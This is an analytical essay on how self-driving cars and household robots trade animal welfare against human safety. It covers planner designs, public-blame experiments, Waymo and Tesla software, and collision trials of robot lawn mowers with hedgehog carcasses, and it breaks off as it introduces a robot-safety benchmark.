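People will probably judge an autonomous car and a human driver alike when the choice is plainly between a person's life and a dog's. Chen and Xie cite Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff, who observe that judgements of humans and machines are unlikely to differ where most people already favour one answer, and the Moral Machine found a strong preference for humans over pets. Opinion is likely to be more divided when a dog's death is weighed against a slight danger to the driver behind, and people might then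 hold a machine to a different standard.

The reaction to programmers may also carry over to cases involving animals. People may judge engineers who give foxes a weight of zero more severely than a driver who fails to brake for a fox, even if the same number of foxes die. The engineers set a policy calmly and in advance, whereas the driver made one bad decision under pressure. But participants in the mine experiment were reacting to the deliberate killing of a human being, and they might care much less about a policy on foxes.

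The rescue experiments tested only choices between humans, but they suggest that people might sympathize with animals, because a dog can't be culpable. People might judge a car that hits a dog to spare a drunk pedestrian more harshly than a driver who does the same. However, a choice between two culpable people and one innocent person is much more evenly balanced than a choice between a person and a dog, so it would be reckless to weaken a pedestrian's protection on this evidence.

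### From vignettes to real accidents

Vignettes, the short stories used in these experiments, are useful for finding out which facts change people's judgments. For example, only a controlled comparison can show that people blame a car less when a human shares control, because real crashes differ in too many other ways. Vignettes are worse at predicting how angry people will be.

Wording alone can change an experiment's result. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants at first held a human more responsible for bad side effects than for good ones. When the researchers removed language about the agent's state of mind and clarified the question, participants held both humans and robots more responsible for good effects than for bad ones. Journalists describing a crash also choose between phrases such as "the car decided" and "the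 car failed to detect", and their choice could influence readers in a similar way.

Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, found that people were more willing to punish a robot in online studies than in the laboratory, where they wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. Nearly all the evidence on blame comes from online studies, so it may exaggerate how readily people blame or punish the machine itself, and they may blame or punish the company instead.

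Awad and Levine argue that their scenarios match real life, because press coverage of fatal Tesla and Uber crashes also focused on the human drivers. For instance, rumours spread that the Tesla driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. But those crashes helped prompt the research and had much the same structure as its scenarios, so the scenarios did not independently predict the coverage. Awad and Levine also point out that what people say differs from what they do mostly when they predict their own actions, and less when they judge somebody else's. If so, such scenarios are probably a better guide to whom people will blame than to whether they will stop taking robotaxis.

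They add that the public hears about real accidents along with upsetting details, opinion pieces and the views of community leaders. These influences may be especially strong when the victim is an animal. A participant who reads that a car hit "a cat" has little reason to dwell on it, but the anger after a robotaxi killed KitKat was about a particular cat with a name. A company that tested its rule only on nameless animals could badly underestimate the public's reaction.

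## How vehicle software encodes the trade-off

Researchers have published several methods for building safety or ethics into a car's planner. Four of the best known protect people in different ways, and none includes a separate category for animals. Companies that run cars on public roads describe another kind of software, which learns much of its driving from data. Training can give a dog's life a definite weight in this software, even if nobody chose that weight or wrote it down.

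### Costs and constraints

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) shows how engineers can translate two kinds of moral rule into the mathematics used to steer a car. Consequentialist rules, which judge actions by their results, correspond to costs, which the planner keeps as low as it can but accepts in return for enough benefit elsewhere. Deontological rules, which treat some actions as wrong even when their results are good, correspond to constraints, which the planner may not violate whatever the benefit.

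Their basic cost function keeps the car on its path without jerking the wheel:

J = C₁ × Σ e(i)² + C₂ × Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, and δ(i) is the steering angle. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path.

An engineer could add collisions with pedestrians to this formula and give them a very large weight. Gerdes and Thornton advise against it, because a formula in which one cost is far larger than the others can produce erratic or extreme movements. They make avoiding collisions a constraint instead. If any movement avoids the collision, the car makes that movement, however sharply it has to steer.

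Sometimes no movement satisfies every constraint. Engineers then let the planner break constraints for a very high penalty, and they set different penalties to create an order of priority. Gerdes and Thornton use the ranking that Goodall criticised: pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then "any other object". They would mostly treat traffic laws as penalties rather than strict constraints, since human drivers bend them all the time. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane. A car that may never cross a lane boundary stops and blocks everyone behind it, while a car that can cross at a penalty drives around the obstacle when the way is clear.

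By default, the software classes a dog as an "other object", like a cardboard box, because a dog is not a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. Avoiding objects is still a constraint, so on an empty road the car would brake as hard as necessary, regardless of comfort. But the planner would penalise hitting a dog and hitting a bin equally, and would hit the dog rather than scrape another car.

If another car is close behind, the outcome depends on which car is held responsible for a rear-end crash. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that a car's duty is only to avoid initiating collisions. If the crash is attributed to the following driver, the car in front brakes hard for the dog, and equally hard for the box. If it is attributed to the car in front, that car gives the driver behind priority over the dog.

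Gerdes and Thornton rank collisions rather than injuries because a car's sensors reveal too little to predict injuries well. They accept that this will sometimes cause a worse result, such as heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

### Spreading risk among road users

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, do try to estimate injuries. Their planner generates many possible movements and calculates what each would mean for every road user nearby. As in the Google patent, the planner multiplies probability by harm, which it measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

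H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Δv is the sudden change in speed of the person's vehicle or body, and c_area depends on where the impact falls. The researchers fitted the coefficients to American crash records and left out age, sex and other personal traits.

The planner then discards any movement whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. For example, it stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would be too dangerous. It scores the remaining movements for risk, comfort and progress. If every movement exceeds the maximum, it scores them all for risk alone.

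The score for risk combines four principles:

- The average risk to all road users should be low.
- Differences in risk between road users should be small.
- The worst harm that anyone could suffer should be small, even if it is unlikely.
- Risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, counts for somewhat less.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks each produced. Their planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less risk than the selfish one did, and its own car at about the same risk. In the crashes that happened in the simulation, the two planners did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but there were few crashes to compare.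 The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers had to leave out the principle about responsibility.

On this planner's scale, a harm of 0 means a collision that hurts no human, so hitting an animal counts only to the extent that it harms the people in the car. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary animal at 50 km/h, the formula for Δv gives a change in the car's speed of about 1 km/h for a 30 kg dog and 10.5 km/h for a 400 kg moose. The dog therefore adds almost nothing to the harm score, and the moose probably adds too little, because the formula ignores the danger of its body coming through the windscreen.

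Adding the dog to the list of road users would not fix this. The second principle would then penalise any gap between the dog's risk and a person's, and the planner could close the gap by endangering the person. Counting animals would also distort the average risk. Ten birds sitting safely on the verge would raise the number of road users from two to twelve and cut the average risk to a sixth of its previous value, so comfort and speed would count for more relative to risk.

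The maximum acceptable risk is a more promising way to account for animals, because a planner could treat every movement below the limit as safe enough for people and then choose the one that does least harm to animals. This would be a threshold rule, but it would limit total risk instead of added risk. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit and the weights for society to decide, and use equal weights only as an example.

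### Claims and valences

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose a method called Ethical Valence Theory in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. Under this method, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much the public wants to protect that kind of person. Their sample ranking puts young pedestrians at the top and adult passengers at the bottom, although they acknowledge that the German ethics code forbids distinctions by age.

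A "moral profile" then determines how the car weighs its passengers' safety against everyone else's. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the highest-ranked person unless its passengers would face severe injury. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless someone of higher rank would face severe injury.

In one worked example, a car travelling at 54 km/h must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Every option is severe for the passengers, so the altruistic profile protects them by running over the pedestrian, while the egoistic profile steers into the wall. At 27 km/h the two profiles swap choices. The profiles' names are therefore a poor guide to what the car will do, and a slight change in speed near the point where they swap could reverse its choice.

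Evans and colleagues define harm as something that a human suffers. A designer could put dogs at the bottom of the ranking, but this would rarely make a difference, because the method takes over only when every possible movement would endanger a person or break a traffic rule. If the car can avoid both by hitting a dog, the situation does not count as a dilemma, and the ordinary planner handles it. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that keeps the valences and characterises the risk of each possible accident with parameters fixed in advance.

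### Safe distances that rank nobody

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines what a careful driver must do, without comparing victims. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

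The first rule requires a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a for its reaction time ρ, then brakes at rate b or harder. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

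If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 23 metres. Raising b to 6 reduces it to about 14. These constants build an everyday trade-off between safety and speed into the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, because very cautious values would stop traffic from flowing and loose ones would allow crashes.

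They apply the same approach to pedestrians "or other road users", with different constants. A pedestrian standing in a residential street, who might take half a second to react and can accelerate and stop at 2 metres per second squared, needs a clear radius of 50 centimetres. An animal that could accelerate and stop three times as fast would need 1.5 metres. But their proof that accidents won't happen assumes that all other road users also respond properly to danger, and a kangaroo can't be relied on to do that.

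The model doesn't specify whether an animal counts as a road user. If it does, the fifth rule requires the car to avoid it when this wouldn't cause another accident. The car may not swerve into another road user's safe distance. It may brake hard, up to the model's assumed maximum, even if another car is following too closely, because the driver behind is responsible for keeping the gap. That driver can still be hurt, as under Davnall's rule.

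### One dog under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A dog runs out in front of a car that has another vehicle close behind it, and the car's planner has three options. The two right-hand columns show each option's weighted harm if a dog's death counts for 0.003 or 0.01 of a serious human injury.

| Movement | Chance of serious human injury | Chance of killing the dog | Total at 0.003 | Total at 0.01 |
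|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0028 | 0.0091 |
| Brake hard | 0.0005 | 0.6 | 0.0023 | 0.0065 |
| Swerve | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.0043 | 0.0050 |

Under strict human priority, the car brakes gently because this is the safest of the three options for people. If driving on without braking were safer, the rule would require that.

Now suppose the car is allowed to increase the risk to people by up to 0.001 compared with gentle braking. Hard braking adds 0.0004 and swerving 0.0039, so the car brakes hard.

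A planner that uses weighted harm brakes hard if the dog's weight is 0.003 and swerves if it is 0.01. It switches at the weight w that makes the two totals equal:

0.0005 + 0.6w = 0.004 + 0.1w

0.5w = 0.0035

w = 0.007

Over 10,000 such encounters, if the cars swerve instead of braking hard, 5,000 more dogs survive and 35 more people are seriously injured, or one person for every 143 dogs. A weight above 0.007 implies that this trade-off is worth it. The same calculation for the choice between gentle and hard braking gives a switching point of about 0.0013, or one injured person for every 750 dogs saved.

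The number of dogs also matters. If three dogs run out together and the same chances apply to the whole group, their weights of 0.003 each add up to 0.009 and the car swerves. Under the threshold rule, the car still brakes hard.

The probabilities should be checked as carefully as the weight. If the true risk of swerving were 0.002 instead of 0.004, the switching point would fall from 0.007 to 0.003. A planner that used 0.004 would then brake hard in cases where its designers' own values favoured swerving. Strict human priority is also vulnerable to such errors, because a tiny mistake in estimating the risk to people can change which movement looks safest.

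### Classes, thresholds and false alarms

All of these rules depend on the software detecting the dog. Before any planner scores a movement, engineers have decided which kinds of object the software can recognise, what confidence level a detection must reach before the car reacts, and how often the car may brake unnecessarily.

The trade-off depends first on which classes of object the software can recognize. If a system has one class for all animals, its designers cannot give a dog more protection than a pigeon. If it has no class for animals, it may group them with litter. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) reports that cars can also have trouble distinguishing people from shop mannequins, delivery robots and advertisements with pictures of people. A car that put humans first could then hit a dog to spare a mannequin. In the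 same article, Peter Singer points out that some systems are worse at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians, partly because of biased training data. Those pedestrians therefore get less protection, even though nobody wrote a rule to that effect.

The next decision is how sure the software must be. Let p be the probability that something really is in the road, M the cost of failing to brake for it, and F the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

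p > F / (F + M)

If designers consider hitting a child 10,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake when there is even a 0.01% chance that a child is there. If they consider hitting a dog 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake only when the chance that a dog is there is at least about 2%. If they consider hitting a squirrel only as bad as a needless stop, the chance should be at least 50%. These figures are invented, but any threshold that treats a collision differently from a needless stop implies a similar comparison.

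A car keeps moving while its software waits to be sure of what it has detected. At 50 km/h, it covers about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, a third of the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. Setting a high confidence threshold for small animals can therefore amount to deciding not to brake for them in time. This may be justified, because a needless hard stop can injure the driver behind. But the threshold applies even when nobody is behind, unless engineers make it depend on the traffic.

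Animals sometimes benefit when the software is uncertain about what it has detected. If an object is almost certainly a dog but has a 1% chance of being a crawling child, the costs above give the possible child twice the weight of the probable dog, and the car brakes hard. A better classifier would rule out the child and remove most of the reason to brake. Improving a car's ability to recognise dogs could therefore make it more dangerous to them, unless designers also raise the cost assigned to hitting a dog.

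Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish sensing mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort, and hold the first kind to a far stricter standard. This is sensible engineering, but someone has to decide which kind of mistake it is when a car fails to detect a hedgehog. If safety means human safety, the mistake is neither kind, because the passengers won't feel the car hit the animal.

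Tests can also contain unstated choices about what the software should avoid hitting. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes Waymo's method of testing its software in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. These tests show how well the software avoids dogs only if the test designers include dogs among the road users.

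### Driving learned from data

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's current software uses a large neural network. One part of the network combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. The network then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's movements. A separate onboard software layer checks each movement before the car carries it out.

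Waymo trains this driver partly by reinforcement learning. The software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and training adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A second AI system, the Critic, checks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the Critic assesses safety, obedience to traffic law and how comfortable the braking feels. The company wants "the data, rather than brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant.

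Neither document mentions animals. Both appeared at a time when several pet deaths had drawn attention to Waymo, according to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025). A spokesperson denied that the 2025 document was a response to bad press. Waymo's cars do detect animals. In 2019, its safety chief, Deborah Hersman, included animals in a list of things the cars constantly look for and whose movements they predict, according to Smart Cities Dive. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a car that stopped when dogs ran into the street, but children were running behind them, so the incident can't show how hard the car would have braked for the dogs alone.

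It is also unclear whether the checking layer protects animals. Waymo says the layer tests movements against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risk a collision. This resembles Gerdes and Thornton's constraints, applied to a learned planner. If the layer counts only collisions with people, vehicles and solid objects, a cat's safety depends entirely on what the network has learned.

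Tesla has been more explicit about animals. Its driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), shows how training can change the trade-off. In April 2026, Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3* (2026) reported that a new version reacted 20% faster and handled small animals better. Elon Musk said Tesla puts a lot of effort into not running animals over. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*, engineers concentrated reinforcement learning on harder examples and were "adding rewards for better proactive safety".

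A reward of this kind is a weight, even though it never appears in the car's software. If the penalty is 20 for hitting a squirrel and 1 for a hard stop, training favours a hard stop whenever it lowers the chance of hitting the squirrel by more than 5 percentage points. Doubling the squirrel penalty halves that threshold. The training examples matter too, since a penalty for hitting hedgehogs has no effect if no hedgehog appears in them. Engineers can therefore change how a car treats an animal by adding more examples of that animal, without changing the rewards.

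Tesla also trains its network on recordings of people driving. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", as Teslarati reports. He argued that robots trained on human data learn to value what humans value. One of his examples is a car that must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A 2026 talk, *this will have the lowest cost of transportation*, adds the example of waiting for chickens and geese to cross.

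The argument for copying human drivers is fairly convincing for puddles and geese, where most drivers behave sensibly and have time to think. It is weaker for emergencies and ordinary speed, because the network also learns drivers' reflex swerves and speeding. The network also can't distinguish a driver who decided not to brake for a squirrel from one who never saw it. The value-of-life models from the simulator experiments at least give each obstacle a number that people can inspect and reject.

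Companies can filter out or penalise bad driving, and recordings of human driving are becoming less important. Waymo once relied heavily on manual driving, but most of its data now comes from its own driverless cars. This removes some human failings, but how the cars treat animals increasingly depends on the rewards the company sets and on what its Critic flags as a mistake.

Older driving software made some of these choices easier to find. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes how engineers changed the way cars handled yellow lights in a 2023 recall. They modelled the decision as a "tradeoff framework" based on how hard the car would have to brake, how long it would need to clear the junction, and how far it would get before the light turned red. An outsider could at least ask how much each factor counted. By contrast, Tesla's *Article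 39*, a page about the exemptions it seeks from an international regulation on driver assistance, describes the car's path as the result of "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation.

Waymo also objects to systems that nobody can inspect. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors are taking risks by relying more and more on a single network to turn sensor data into steering, because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors' approach, and its own checks don't show how much weight its software gives to harming a dog either.

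Outsiders could still measure a learned rule without reading the network. They could put a simulated dog in front of the car, vary the distance to the vehicle behind, and record the distance at which the car switches from hard to gentle braking. They could then combine that switching point with estimates of the risks to work out the implied weight, as above. They would need to repeat the test many times with different animals, speeds and weather, because a network may not apply the same weight in every situation.

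### The engineers' reply

When asked about crash dilemmas, engineers often say they don't rank victims. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) similarly says that companies teach cars to drive safely and avoid harm altogether, as human drivers learn to do, and that stories about choosing whom to kill may make the public distrust the cars needlessly. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that trolley cases distract people from how the cars work and how much influence humans have over the cars' decisions.

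The reply seems right about rankings, since nothing Waymo or Tesla has published describes a list of whom to hit first, and three of the four research designs above don't rank people by age or status. But a car can trade one victim's safety against another's without such a list. The penalty for hard braking, the confidence threshold and the choice of training examples together determine how much danger the car will accept to protect a dog. A rule to "avoid all harm" doesn't determine how hard to brake when braking harder raises one risk and lowers another.

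Gerdes has since offered a different answer in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, which describes work with Ford. Gerdes argues that the solution already exists in the social contract between drivers, which traffic laws and courts have set out. If a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane, for example, engineers should look to the duties every driver already has rather than invent a new ethical theory.

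This approach handles conflicts between people better than a ranking does, because everyone on the road knows what to expect. It is much less useful for animals, which have no part in that contract. Where the law allows either gentle or hard braking, the engineers' penalties and thresholds still determine which the car uses.

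## Household robots in prototypes, trials and safety tests

Robot vacuum cleaners and mowers move slowly enough to stop for almost any animal they detect, but in trials with dead hedgehogs, mowers almost never detected the animal before touching it. The problem is harder for home robots that cook or carry things, because stopping for a pet can hurt a person. Google DeepMind has published safety tests for the AI models that control such robots, but the tests are mainly about people and provide little evidence of how a robot would respond to a cat.

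### A decision tree for a vacuum cleaner

A simple robot can use a tree of yes-or-no questions, rather than a cost function, to treat some animals differently from others. Bendel's *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* describes how to write such a tree, with notes that give the reasons for each question. The notes must include moral reasons, and designers can add reasons of cost or safe operation. Bendel thinks a designer can manage 10 to 20 questions, which is few enough to show on one screen and check for mistakes.

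Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, applies the method to a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. As the robot cleans, it works through these questions:

1. Is anything in the way? If not, the robot keeps cleaning.
2. Is it an animal? If not, the robot treats it as an object, though it might still stop for a dropped ring.
3. Could the robot suck it in? A cat is too large, so the robot can carry on.
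4. Is it a kind of animal that the owner wants gone? If so, the robot vacuums it up. If not, the robot stops and can alert the owner.

A ladybird and a spider both reach the last question, but the robot spares only the ladybird because the decision tree has an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies. Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach, but points out that some people vacuum specifically to get rid of spiders. Buyers who disagree could choose a different model or have theirs modified. Innovation Toronto describes a version in which the owner sets in advance which creatures the robot spares.

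Bendel uses the example to answer critics who say that moral machines are impossible without a global ethics. Bendel argues that in many household situations only the residents' morality counts, and the robot does what its owner would have done anyway. This is a good answer to the critics, since people can build a useful machine without first agreeing about spiders, but it is a weak account of what the spider is owed. A ladybird probably can't suffer more than a spider can, so the decision tree protects it mainly because people like it. The argument also doesn't extend far beyond the house, because a hedgehog on the lawn doesn't belong to the mower's owner, and German law forbids injuring it whatever the owner thinks.

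The branch for cats is weak in a different way because it covers only the risk of the robot sucking the animal in, not the risk of it frightening a cat or running over its tail. Bendel says the robot needn't shut down for people either, because it can't suck them in. However, anyone who reads the tree can find the assumption that suction is the only danger and object to it.

A tree of yes-or-no questions also doesn't show how sure the robot is. To recognise a ladybird, Bendel would combine colour sensors, a check for spots and image recognition, because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted. A needless stop matters much less for a vacuum cleaner than for a car, so the robot could reasonably stop even if there were only a 10% chance of a ladybird. In Bendel's tree for cars, the car brakes for any person within 40 metres, and its response to animals depends on their species. It does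 not brake for insects or molluscs, because doing so would be uneconomical. The tree would need further questions about how close the next car is, and yes-or-no answers record distance poorly.

Bendel's teams have built some of these designs. Robophilosophy's *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering* lists LADYBIRD among nine that exist as working artefacts. Another is HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a mower that four developers built between June 2019 and January 2020. Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026) explains that a thermal camera detects warm objects and image recognition then checks whether they are hedgehogs, with a lamp to help at night. If the system identifies a hedgehog, the mower stops. The developers trained it on hundreds of photographs, and the website says it identifies hedgehogs "quite accurately". How many hedgehogs it misses is more important, because the blades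 could injure them.

### Mowers and dead hedgehogs

The best evidence on mowers already on sale comes from collision tests with animal carcasses. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They ran 216 tests, using one hedgehog from each of four weight classes for each model and placing it in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and upright facing the mower. In most tests, the mower started three metres away so that it reached full speed, and the researchers graded the result.

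| Grade | What the mower did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Turned away without touching the hedgehog |
| 1 | Nudged it, then turned away |
| 2 | Flipped or partly lifted it, then turned away |
| 3 | Drove onto it without breaking the skin |
| 4 | Drove onto it and injured it with the blades |

No mower achieved a grade of 0 in any test. None detected the youngest hedgehogs, which weighed under 200 grams, even by touch. In 36 tests, the mower passed over one of these hedgehogs without visible damage because the hedgehog's body was lower than the blades. In the other 180 tests, the blades injured the carcass 45 times. The injuries ranged from small puncture wounds to disembowelment and, in one case, partial decapitation. A small wound can also kill a hedgehog if it becomes infected.

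Seven mower models never injured a hedgehog carcass, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 did so in eight of its nine graded tests. Buyers could therefore have protected hedgehogs by choosing a different mower if shops had displayed the results.

*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) describes a second round of trials, covering 19 models. This time the carcasses all weighed between 250 and 600 grams, like young hedgehogs that have recently left their mothers, and the researchers placed them in six positions. In one test, a mower turned away before touching the hedgehog, but it drove onto the carcass when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that on the first run it had detected something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test. The newest models generally did less harm, although they still had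 to touch the hedgehog to detect it.

Height predicted injuries better than weight or girth. The risk was highest for hedgehogs about 7 cm tall, probably because very low animals fit under the blades and tall ones push against the mower's body. Posture made little difference, though hedgehogs standing at an angle to the mower may have been at slightly greater risk. The researchers used frozen carcasses in 12 tests to see whether a live animal's tense muscles might protect it. They found no clear difference, but with only 12 tests they could easily have missed one.

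Dead hedgehogs also can't run away, so carcass trials measure only what happens when a hedgehog stays put, and probably overstate how often an encounter ends in injury. In *Facing Danger*, researchers tested how live hedgehogs reacted to disarmed mowers. Rasmussen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that hedgehogs tended either to run or to stay upright. The most common posture, at 43%, was standing with the snout tucked in, which the researchers could not reproduce with a carcass.

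### A proposed safety test

Rasmussen and colleagues want a standard test that would let manufacturers label a mower as safe for hedgehogs. A tester would use two dummies, one 7 cm tall and under 400 grams, the other at least 10 cm tall and over 600 grams. The mower would approach each dummy 60 times on a coconut mat, 20 times head-on and 20 times with the dummy turned to each side. It would earn the label only if every result was graded 0, 1 or 2, and a single grade 4 would mean it failed the test.

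The researchers hope that CENELEC, a European body that sets standards for electrical products, will add the test to its rules for robot mowers. Those rules already require some safeguards, such as blades that stop when something lifts the mower. This feature protected some of the carcasses, but in other tests the mower kept cutting.

The proposed test is strict, but 120 trials can't show that a mower is harmless. A mower that injures one in every hundred hedgehogs it hits still has about a 30% chance of completing 120 trials without injuring a dummy. The test also leaves out the smallest hedgehogs, which no mower detected in 2020. Rasmussen and colleagues note that young hedgehogs this small probably stay in the nest during ordinary gardening, but orphans may not.

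The test dummy poses a more serious problem for mowers with better sensors. The version under development in 2023 had no head, to make its front and back identical. A camera trained to recognise real hedgehogs might ignore it, and a mower like HAPPY HEDGEHOG, which first detects warm objects, might never check cold plastic. Such a mower could fail the test even if it protected live hedgehogs very well. If its maker then trained it on pictures of the dummy, it could pass without being much better at recognising real ones. Testers could avoid both problems by heating the dummy and giving it a realistic face.

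### Injured hedgehogs and night bans

Collision trials can't show how many hedgehogs mowers injure in real gardens. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 hedgehogs with cuts, reported by 71 people and care centres over 16 months. At least 175 died, including 115 that vets or carers put down. By the end of the study, 120 had recovered, and the fate of the rest was unknown. About 60% of the hedgehogs had wounds more than 12 hours old when found.

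Strimmers or scythes, rather than robots, may have injured many of these hedgehogs. Berger tried to separate the causes by comparing days of the week, because German noise rules ban most garden machines on Sundays but allow the quieter robot mowers. If robots caused most of the cuts, fresh injuries should be unusually common on Sundays. Slightly more of the hedgehogs were found at weekends, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Berger argues that if other machines were mainly responsible, there should have been fewer cuts on Sundays, and there weren't.

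That is a reasonable point, but only 121 hedgehogs had fresh wounds, or about 17 for each day of the week, so even a real dip could be hard to detect. People are also home more at weekends and notice more animals. The reports came through a Facebook group, and many large care centres were too busy to take part, so 370 isn't an estimate of the national total. The reports show that cuts kill many hedgehogs, but not what share of the injuries robots caused.

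Some German cities have banned robot mowing at night without waiting for better figures. Chemnitz forbids it from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise, to protect hedgehogs and other small vertebrates. Breaking News English's *Robot lawn mowers are a danger to hedgehogs* reports night-time bans in Munich and Cologne. The mayor of Lüneburg has called for a national ban, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). A night-time ban seems sensible because it inconveniences owners little and some mowers performed badly in the trials, even though nobody knows how many hedgehogs it will save.

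### Better detection, safer blades or restricted hours

Detection would be the best remedy if it worked, because the mower would stop without touching the hedgehog. The fastest Husqvarna mowers travel at about 39 metres a minute, so one that detected a hedgehog half a metre away would have three-quarters of a second, which is enough time to stop.

The results so far are poor. The one model with a camera in the 2021 study, a Robomow, injured the carcass in 3 of 11 tests. Cameras and image recognition have improved a lot since then, and Robotics and Automation News reports that Segway Navimow has developed mowers that use cameras and lidar to detect and avoid animals. The Navimow in the 2023 trials had no camera, so its results can't be used to judge the newer system. An independent test with realistic dummies, at night and in long grass, would be much better evidence than the manufacturer's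 description.

Safer blades reduce harm even when detection fails. Pivoting blades fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, whereas fixed blades stay exposed. A skid plate shields whatever is beneath the blades. The table shows how often mowers with and without these features injured a carcass in the 2021 study.

| Feature | Injuries | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
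| Fixed blades | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| Pivoting blades | 18 of 130 | 14% |
| No skid plate | 44 of 142 | 31% |
| Skid plate | 1 of 38 | 3% |

These differences are large but less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model went through the same test about ten times, so 50 tests of fixed blades are evidence about just five mowers. When Rasmussen and colleagues allowed for differences between models in 2023, they found no reliable effect of any technical feature. But only two of the 19 mowers had fixed blades, so that result is only weak evidence against pivoting ones. Pivoting blades probably help, but they don't make a mower safe, since the Honda that injured eight of nine carcasses had them.

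Restricting mowing hours protects hedgehogs from both old and new mowers, and the only drawback for owners is inconvenience. Rasmussen and colleagues recommend mowing only in daylight and checking the lawn first. Some manufacturers give similar advice, including Gardena, which tells owners in *Using robotic lawnmowers in a way that helps protect hedgehogs and butterflies* to run their mowers during the day. But hedgehogs are occasionally active in daylight, and young hares and fledglings may also be on the lawn.

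Daytime mowing may also shift some risk to people, because children play in gardens in the afternoon and are asleep at night. Strict human priority, read literally, could therefore favour mowing at night despite the risk to hedgehogs. Few people would accept this, since an owner can protect both by mowing on a weekday morning when the children are at school.

For now, restricted hours are the most dependable of the three remedies, and good blades are worth having in case a hedgehog is out by day. Manufacturers could make the hours easier to keep by programming mowers to calculate sunset from their location and the date, and to stay in their charging stations at night unless the owner changes the setting. If detection passes a realistic test, cities could exempt mowers that have it from the restrictions.

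### Written rules for general-purpose robots

A robotic mower only cuts grass, but a home robot may have to load a dishwasher, carry soup and tidy up around a sleeping dog. No one could draw a decision tree for every such situation, so some developers use large AI models that interpret camera images and spoken requests, and give the models written rules to follow.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Their ASIMOV benchmark is a collection of test questions. A typical question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and asks whether an instruction is undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements.

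The questions come from three sources:

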